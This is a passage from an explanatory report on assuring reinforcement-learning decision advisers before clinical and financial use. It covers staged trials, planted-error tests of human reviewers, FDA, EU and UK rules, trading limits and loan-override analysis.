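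The next step is a silent trial on live cases, like the "shadow mode" planned for the AI Clinician, in which nobody treating the patients sees the model's suggestions. It can reveal faults that a cleaned research database hides, such as a lactate result that arrives 90 minutes late or a weight entered in pounds. It also shows how often the model would make a hazardous suggestion for this hospital's patients. The trial should end if that rate exceeds a limit fixed in advance, or if data regularly arrive too late for the decision. A silent trial cannot show what physicians would do with the advice or what would happen to patients who received the suggested doses.

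In supervised use, a few trained physicians see the suggestions while a senior colleague watches for problems. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, covers small early studies of this kind. Researchers who follow it report how often users agreed with the system, what errors occurred, how usable the system was and how users' performance changed as they learned. The guideline makes studies more informative but does not certify the system. There is good reason to stop supervised use if physicians cannot tell which patients the model is meant for, or if they accept a suggestion that reviewers judge dangerous.

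Only a controlled trial can show whether patients do better. Habli and colleagues put 90-day mortality among patients like the AI Clinician's at about 20%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall to 18% takes about 6,000 patients in each group. This rises to about 9,000 if the hospital randomises physicians instead of patients, assuming that each physician treats 50 trial patients and that outcomes among one physician's patients are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.01). Jia and colleagues cite doubts that such trials are practical and earlier work suggesting before-and-after studies instead. Those are cheaper, but a change in the mix of patients could explain the result, as with the Polish colonoscopy study. The trial should stop early if mortality is higher with the advice. If mortality is no better and the advice brings no other benefit, the hospital has no reason to adopt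 it.

Monitoring has to continue after adoption because the software changes the setting in which it works. Habli and colleagues conclude that a safety case written once, before launch, is not enough. Zhao recommends tracking suggested doses, overrides, data quality and outcomes for different groups of patients, and responding to a material change with a review, withdrawal or a new prospective study. Later records will contain doses that the model influenced. If developers retrain the model on those records, it will partly learn from its own advice, and its agreement with clinicians could rise without any improvement in care.

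### When a study finds no harm

Early studies often report that no patient suffered a particular harm. If the true risk is p for each patient, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Patients without the harm | Highest risk still compatible with the result |
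|---|---|
| 15 | about 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matches the planned size of the AI Clinician's first study in patients. The approximation gives 20% for that row, slightly more than the exact figure. If an error kills one patient in 1,000, a study of 300 patients has a 74% chance of ending with no such deaths.

The bound holds only if patients are independent and resemble future ones, and if someone would notice the harm. Three thousand doses given to 100 patients therefore do not count as 3,000 cases. The bound suits an event that staff can recognise and trace, such as an infusion at ten times the intended dose. It is of little use for deaths from sepsis, where the hospital needs a comparison group because many patients will die whether or not the model is at fault.

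### Testing the physician and the model together

Simulation is a more efficient way than live use to learn whether physicians catch bad suggestions, because researchers can plant as many known errors as they need. In live use, if one suggestion in 100 is unsafe, 1,000 suggestions provide only ten tests of a physician's judgement, and each test puts a patient at risk.

By the same arithmetic, doctors who catch all of 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. The planted errors should include subtle ones and be rare enough that doctors do not come to expect them. To test whether recording a dose first changes the final decision, one group of doctors should record a dose before and after seeing the suggestion, and a second group should see the suggestion straight away.

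One afternoon in a simulator cannot show the effects of months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with repeated use. Their paper covers decision aids in general, not RL specifically, and defines four effects that a longer trial could measure. Suppose physicians in a hypothetical trial made the following numbers of correct decisions in the sixth month.

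| Physician's use of the model | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 70 |
| For the first time in month six | 78 |
| Throughout | 73 |
| Until month six, then unaided | 66 |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, 78 − 70 = 8. The habituation effect is the effect of previous use on assisted decisions, 73 − 78 = −5. Together they add up to the global effect of 3, the difference between having the model throughout and never having it. The skilling effect compares physicians who have just lost the model with those who never had it, 66 − 70 = −4. An ordinary trial would report the gain of 3 but not the fading benefit or the risk to patients when the system is down.

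Randomly showing or hiding the advice for each decision can misestimate even the global effect. Suppose each physician receives advice half the time, and the changes from repeated use are half as large as with constant advice. She then makes 75.5 correct decisions per 100 with the model and 68 without it. The trial would show a gain of 7.5, two and a half times the true figure, because the physicians have already lost some of their unaided skill but do not rely on the model as much as they would with constant advice.

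Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some physicians always have access to the model, some never do, and others gain or lose access at staggered times. With five periods, this design has ten groups, but a design with only two groups would estimate the global effect more efficiently. A single intensive care unit would probably have too few physicians, so several hospitals would need to take part.

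The method also needs adapting for a sepsis adviser. It assumes that one physician's use of the model does not affect another's decisions, which is doubtful on a ward where the team discusses every patient. It also assumes that each decision is a yes-or-no choice about a new patient, whereas RL advice concerns a series of doses for the same patient, and each dose affects the next decision. Researchers could treat a patient's whole stay as one case, but would then need many more patients for each physician.

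### What regulators require

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January that is not legally binding. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must work from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

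A sepsis adviser would probably fail more than one of these conditions. The FDA counts a continuous stream of measurements as a pattern, which rules out an adviser connected to a blood pressure monitor. A version that used only occasional readings would probably still fail the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers whether a decision is time-critical when applying that condition, since a hurried professional may be unable to review the advice independently. The law firm adds that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Another legal summary, JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, reports that the guidance links automation bias to time-critical decisions.

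The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to let a professional do, not what she actually does. A physician cannot check an RL model's explanation against the result of a dose she did not give. Testing whether physicians catch planted errors would therefore be better evidence of independent review than the explanations the software displays.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses the same problem. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Medical devices that need an outside body's approval count as high-risk, which would normally include software that recommends drug doses. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending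 law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, those devices must meet the existing device rules. Article 14 sets no minimum share of bad suggestions that overseers must catch, so a developer could meet it with warnings and training that have little effect.

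In England, two NHS standards require a safety case for health software, in addition to the rules on medical devices. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs the product. This division makes sense for a decision-support system whose safety depends on local staffing, alarms and data. But Jia and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the standards are written for conventional software, whose behaviour engineers specify, and fit poorly with a model that learns its behaviour from records.

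### UpDoc, an insulin adviser with narrow limits

A dosing product can reach patients by limiting what its software may decide. In December 2025, for example, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The physician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The app then collects the patient's readings and gives instructions at home, without a physician approving each new dose.

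UpDoc does not use RL to set doses. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. According to FDA (2025) records, each adjustment is limited by default to 20% up or down, but the physician can change this limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a clinician review.

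Limiting each increase does not limit how high a dose can go. Ten consecutive increases of 20% would multiply a dose by about six, which would take a month if the plan allowed an increase every three days. The maximum dose therefore matters as much as the step limit, and an RL adviser could have both. For vasopressors, however, a 20% limit could itself be dangerous, because a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need a much larger increase at once.

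For the clearance, the company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but it did no clinical testing. The FDA found UpDoc substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin calculator. This is a reasonable basis for clearing a program whose every dose follows from a rule the physician chose. It would be a poor precedent for a learned policy, because neither the physician nor the developer can tell in advance what such a policy will suggest.

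The clearance also covers planned updates. Under US law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, changes within it need no new submission. UpDoc's plan allows new default settings, additional insulins, more dosing options, interface changes and new ways to enter data. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that updates must pass every software test and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

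A plan for an RL adviser would be harder to write, because retraining can change suggestions for patients the developer did not think to check. The plan could require each new version to repeat the hazard tests, stay within fixed dose limits and run silently beside the old version before anyone sees its advice. Those checks would not show how physicians respond to the new suggestions. A version that disagrees with physicians twice as often as the previous one needs another test with them, even if its estimated value is higher.

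## What assurance is needed before financial use?

Banks check their models through model risk management, a practice that long predates proposals for RL advisers. It starts from a list of the bank's models, whereas a hospital's safety case starts from the ways a patient could be harmed. People who did not build the models then look for faults in them. This process suits an RL adviser fairly well, but most of its tests examine the model's output rather than what a trader or loan officer does with it.

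### How banks manage model risk

US regulators described model risk management in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The UK counterpart is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

The first requirement is an inventory of every model that the bank uses, is developing or has retired. In the UK version of this requirement, each entry records the model's purpose, its known limitations, the findings of past reviews and the conditions under which it should work. Each entry also compares the model's intended use with its actual use, which would show if a desk had begun using an adviser built for liquid shares on thinly traded ones. For an RL model, the entry should include the reward, because changing the penalty for trading costs can produce a different policy from the same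 data.

The documentation must let an outside expert understand the model and reproduce its results. This is harder with RL, because training with a different random seed can lead to different suggestions. The developer would need to record the random seeds, the simulator version and the number of policies tried, which is needed to correct the backtest for having selected the best-performing policy.

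Validators then examine the theory, data, code and results. They should have no part in building the model and no stake in its approval. To test a model that advises on hedging, they could retrain it several times, compare it with a standard hedging rule and check whether its reward matches what the desk wants. If a bank uses its own models to calculate capital, the PRA expects its validators and developers to have separate reporting lines.

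Validation achieves little if the bank can ignore it. Regulators therefore ask for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. A validator who finds that the system was trained on very little data from illiquid markets should be able to stop the bank from using it in those markets, even if the trading desk is making money.

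After approval, the bank monitors the model against actual results. The PRA's list of monitoring tests includes "analysis of overrides", but this mainly concerns adjustments to correct a known weakness in a model. A bank would have to extend the analysis to individual decisions to learn whether its traders and loan officers reject the suggestions they should.

### The guidance in late 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps the main elements of model risk management but is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.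 The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but its scope note doesn't define "generative" or "agentic". An RL adviser that only suggests a hedge is probably covered. Connecting the same policy to the bank's order system makes it more dangerous, but the policy may then count as agentic and fall outside the guidance.

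In November 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic systems. It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework is a better fit for an RL policy that can trade, although it creates no new requirements.

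SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to UK banks, building societies and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate capital. It does not apply to UK branches of foreign firms. *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, by Lagan, explains that the PRA extended its use to stress-testing models in April 2026. By August, the online rulebook page for the PRA's *SS1/23* carried a notice that the statement had been updated. This section describes the provisions of the 2023 text.

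That text expressly covers adaptive models, which it calls "dynamic models". Banks should test material changes in them, including changes that build up over time, and compare outputs from before and after a change with actual outcomes. Gradual change is easy to overlook. If a policy retrains every week and each retraining alters a random 2% of its suggestions, about 41% will have changed at least once after six months (1 − 0.98²⁶). SR 26-2 has no separate provision for such models, but it links the timing of validation to how often and how much a model changes. A bank can avoid much of the difficulty by freezing the policy between approvals.

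### From a backtest to real money

The table sets out cautious steps for releasing a hypothetical RL adviser that suggests how a bank should hedge the options it has sold. RTS 6 is the EU's technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The reasons to stop are suggestions rather than legal tests.

| Step | Rule or guidance | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Test on unseen periods | RTS 6 requires testing before deployment; SR 26-2 mentions tests on later periods | The adviser does not beat a standard hedging rule after costs |
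| Test in stressed and simulated markets | RTS 6 requires algorithms to work under stress; SS1/23 expects plausible future scenarios | Losses exceed a limit set in advance |
| Run in shadow on live data | Neither RTS 6 nor SR 26-2 requires this step by name | Data arrive late, or traders judge suggestions dangerous |
| Trade with small capital | RTS 6 requires advance limits on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues | Actual costs are well above simulated ones |
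| Expand within external limits | RTS 6 and the US market-access rule | The adviser repeatedly runs into the limits |

Whether RTS 6 applies depends on how the bank uses the adviser. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which software sets details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human intervention. A trader who reads each suggestion and enters the order herself may fall outside that definition. If she accepts a hedge and software then splits it into hundreds of small orders, the splitting counts as algorithmic trading. The US market-access rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, whether a person or a program chose the order.

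RTS 6 also calls for stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests show only whether the systems can handle the load, so the bank should also check whether the hedges are sensible by simulating a market in which options become expensive to trade or buyers disappear. It should also test the adviser against trading policies from separate training runs, because the price-setting agents described earlier behaved differently with unfamiliar rivals.

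If traders record their own hedges during shadow running, the bank can see where they differ from the adviser's before either can influence the other. Shadow running cannot show how the adviser's recommended trades would move prices, because the bank does not place them.

Small trades reveal only part of that effect. In the simulated market described earlier, selling 10 shares at once cost 0.2 and selling 100 cost 20, a hundred times as much. An adviser whose trades cost little at 1% of their intended size could lose money at full size. The bank should therefore increase the size in stages and compare the costs at each stage with the simulator's predictions. A few weeks of profit at small size would be weak evidence of skill, for the reasons given in the discussion of backtests.

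### Limits outside the learned policy

A penalty in the reward cannot rule out a large position, so the bank needs separate software between the adviser and the market to block any order over a fixed limit.

RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on the number of messages, and on market and credit risk. The US rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold and orders that appear erroneous or duplicated. The broker must generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a fund that uses an RL adviser cannot simply switch off its broker's limits when the adviser recommends more trading. Neither rule sets a maximum daily loss, so the bank has to choose one.

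No single limit is enough. If the largest permitted order is $500,000 and the system can send 20 orders a second, a faulty policy could trade $10 million a second without breaking the limit on order size. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds, by which time the policy could have traded $50 million. A cap of $20 million on total exposure would stop it after two seconds, before anyone had read the alert.

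Trading software that doesn't use RL can also fail this way. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million in its first case under the market-access rule.

RTS 6 also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders. For a hedging adviser, however, cancelling orders leaves the bank exposed to the options it has already sold. If that exposure is equivalent to 100,000 shares and the share price moves $2 against the bank while the adviser is off, the bank loses about $200,000. The shutdown plan therefore needs a fallback, such as a simple hedging rule that traders have practised using.

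A trader who trusts the adviser may also want to lift a limit. RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and only after the risk function has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. These conditions protect against over-reliance better than a warning that the trader can dismiss.

### Duties to borrowers and clients

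US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the main US law against credit discrimination, it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a required score. An RL model may maximise profit over several years, so it might recommend refusing an applicant because she would probably repay early and pay little interest. If the loan officer accepts the recommendation and writes "too much existing debt", the stated reason is plausible but false. The lender needs to know which factors led to the recommendation and, if the officer overruled it, the officer's own reasons.

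Discrimination tests must cover the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations. In a hypothetical example, a model recommends approving 60% of applicants from one group and 54% from another. Officers then reverse a quarter of the refusals in the first group and a tenth of those in the second.

| | First group | Second group | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's recommendations | 60% | 54% | 90% |
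| Final approvals | 70% | 58.6% | 84% |

A test of the model alone would miss the wider gap that the officers created. The lender should investigate that gap, although it is not proof of discrimination because the groups may differ in income or debt. US federal enforcement has given lenders less incentive to investigate since April 2025, when the president ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without discriminatory intent.

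An investment adviser must also consider whether a suggestion suits the client. EU rules require firms to ask about clients' knowledge and experience, objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. Suppose a client has €50,000 and needs €45,000 for a house next spring. An RL policy suggests putting 60% in shares because this has the highest expected return for her stated risk tolerance. A 30% fall in share prices would leave her with €41,000, so the suggestion is unsuitable even if the market forecast is right and she said she was comfortable with risk. Before release, the firm should test the policy on clients with such constraints, including some who give contradictory answers.

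The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Its high-risk list does not include trading models, portfolio advice or the scoring of companies. The duties for credit scoring, including the human oversight described in the clinical discussion, were recently postponed to 2 December 2027. Lenders will also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They cannot avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the score only helps a person prepare to decide, because the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people.

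### When the score is the decision

EU data protection law already limits how far a lender can rely on a nominal human check. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied information to lenders.

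The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

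The judgment does not ban credit scores. The GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a decision is based on contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

The judgment is less clear about a lender's own advisory model, because it concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The court also set no percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. With an in-house model, the main question is whether human involvement is real enough that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. If an officer spent 20 seconds on each of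 1,000 recommended refusals and confirmed 990 of them, that would suggest the involvement was not real. The 99% agreement rate alone would be weaker evidence, since careful officers could agree that often with a very accurate model.

In February 2025, the same court clarified what an explanation must contain, in a case about a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The company has to explain intelligibly which of her data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. A lender using RL could report, for example, that the model would have recommended approval if the applicant had asked for €8,000 instead of €12,000.

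### Evidence that someone really reviews the suggestions

The OCC's framework calls for substantive oversight. According to the National Law Review's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and having to approve too many cases can undermine their review. The journal advises banks to keep records of approvals and overrides. These records are useful only if the bank analyses them by type of case.

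In this invented example, two loan officers each review 1,000 recommendations and overrule 40.

| Type of case | Cases | First officer's overrides | Second officer's overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score far from the cut-off | 800 | 32 (4%) | 8 (1%) |
| Score near the cut-off | 150 | 6 (4%) | 12 (8%) |
| Documents contradict the model's data | 50 | 2 (4%) | 20 (40%) |

Both officers override the model in 4% of cases, but only the second does so more often where the model is more likely to be wrong. The first may be choosing cases almost at random, perhaps to meet a target. A minimum override rate would therefore be a bad rule, because it would reward the first officer's behaviour and encourage unnecessary overrides of an accurate model.

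The time officers spend on each case is weaker evidence, but it can show when a proper review was impossible. An officer who handles 210 cases in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each, which is too little to read a set of accounts. The bank should check whether officers spend longer on contradictory cases, because an average can hide the difference between a few long reviews and hundreds of instant approvals.

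The best evidence is what happened after the overrides. Suppose officers approved 200 loans that the model would have refused, and 12% defaulted. If the bank earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, as before, it breaks even at a default rate of 14.3%, so these overrides made money. But with only 200 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%, which includes rates at which the bank would lose money. With 1,000 loans and the same default rate, the interval would run from about 10% to 14%, and the bank could be fairly confident that the overrides helped.

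When an officer refuses a loan that the system recommended, the bank cannot check the decision against repayment, because a refused applicant has no repayment record. A second officer could review a random sample of refusals without seeing the first decision, though both officers might share the same bias. The bank could also plant test applications with known errors, as proposed for physicians, to see whether officers catch them. This would put no borrower at risk.

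Trading desks can keep similar records, but they should judge overrides by expected cost and risk at the time of the trade as well as by profit.

### Existing rules or rules for AI?

UK regulators mostly hold that existing rules are enough. In October 2025, the PRA met 21 firms to discuss AI under SS1/23 (PRA, 2025). In the slides, the Bank of England (2025) asked whether firms' frameworks were sufficient for the risks. In an April 2026 letter to the chancellor, Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England reported that most participants at its AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. The Bank of England (2026) also recorded that firms valued the room that broad principles leave for innovation. These views come from firms that would have to follow any new rules, so they are better evidence of what suits firms than of what protects customers.

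The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat customers, has taken the same position. In October 2026, its *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the publication covers tools that staff use to support decisions. It followed a recommendation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had criticised regulators in January 2026 for a wait-and-see approach and wanted more practical guidance and AI-specific stress tests.

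The FCA's findings give the committee some support. Some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, and others had no formal process for testing and approving its uses, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. An adaptive RL adviser would be particularly risky in such a firm. But existing principles call for approval before use and monitoring afterwards, so these failures could equally justify stricter supervision instead of new rules.

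In the United States, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI operates safely. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that the April guidance leaves banks to work out for themselves how to treat agentic AI. The OCC's November framework partly answers this objection. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator, but says it sets no new expectations. The agencies also plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, so the US position is not settled.

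The EU has gone further and included duties for credit scoring in the AI Act, and Singapore's financial regulator proposed AI-specific guidelines in November 2025. The case for such rules is strongest where a person's access to credit depends on a system they cannot inspect. It is weaker for trading, where limits on orders and exposure work the same way whether an order comes from RL, a simple formula or a human trader.

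Regulators also differ over how much a human in the loop can contribute. The FCA wants meaningful oversight, not a box-ticking exercise. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think it more important that the firm keeps overall accountability, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Making a senior manager answerable for losses gives her a reason to find out whether reviewers catch bad suggestions. She still needs a way to measure this, and neither SS1/23 nor SR 26-2 sets a minimum share of bad suggestions that reviewers must catch.
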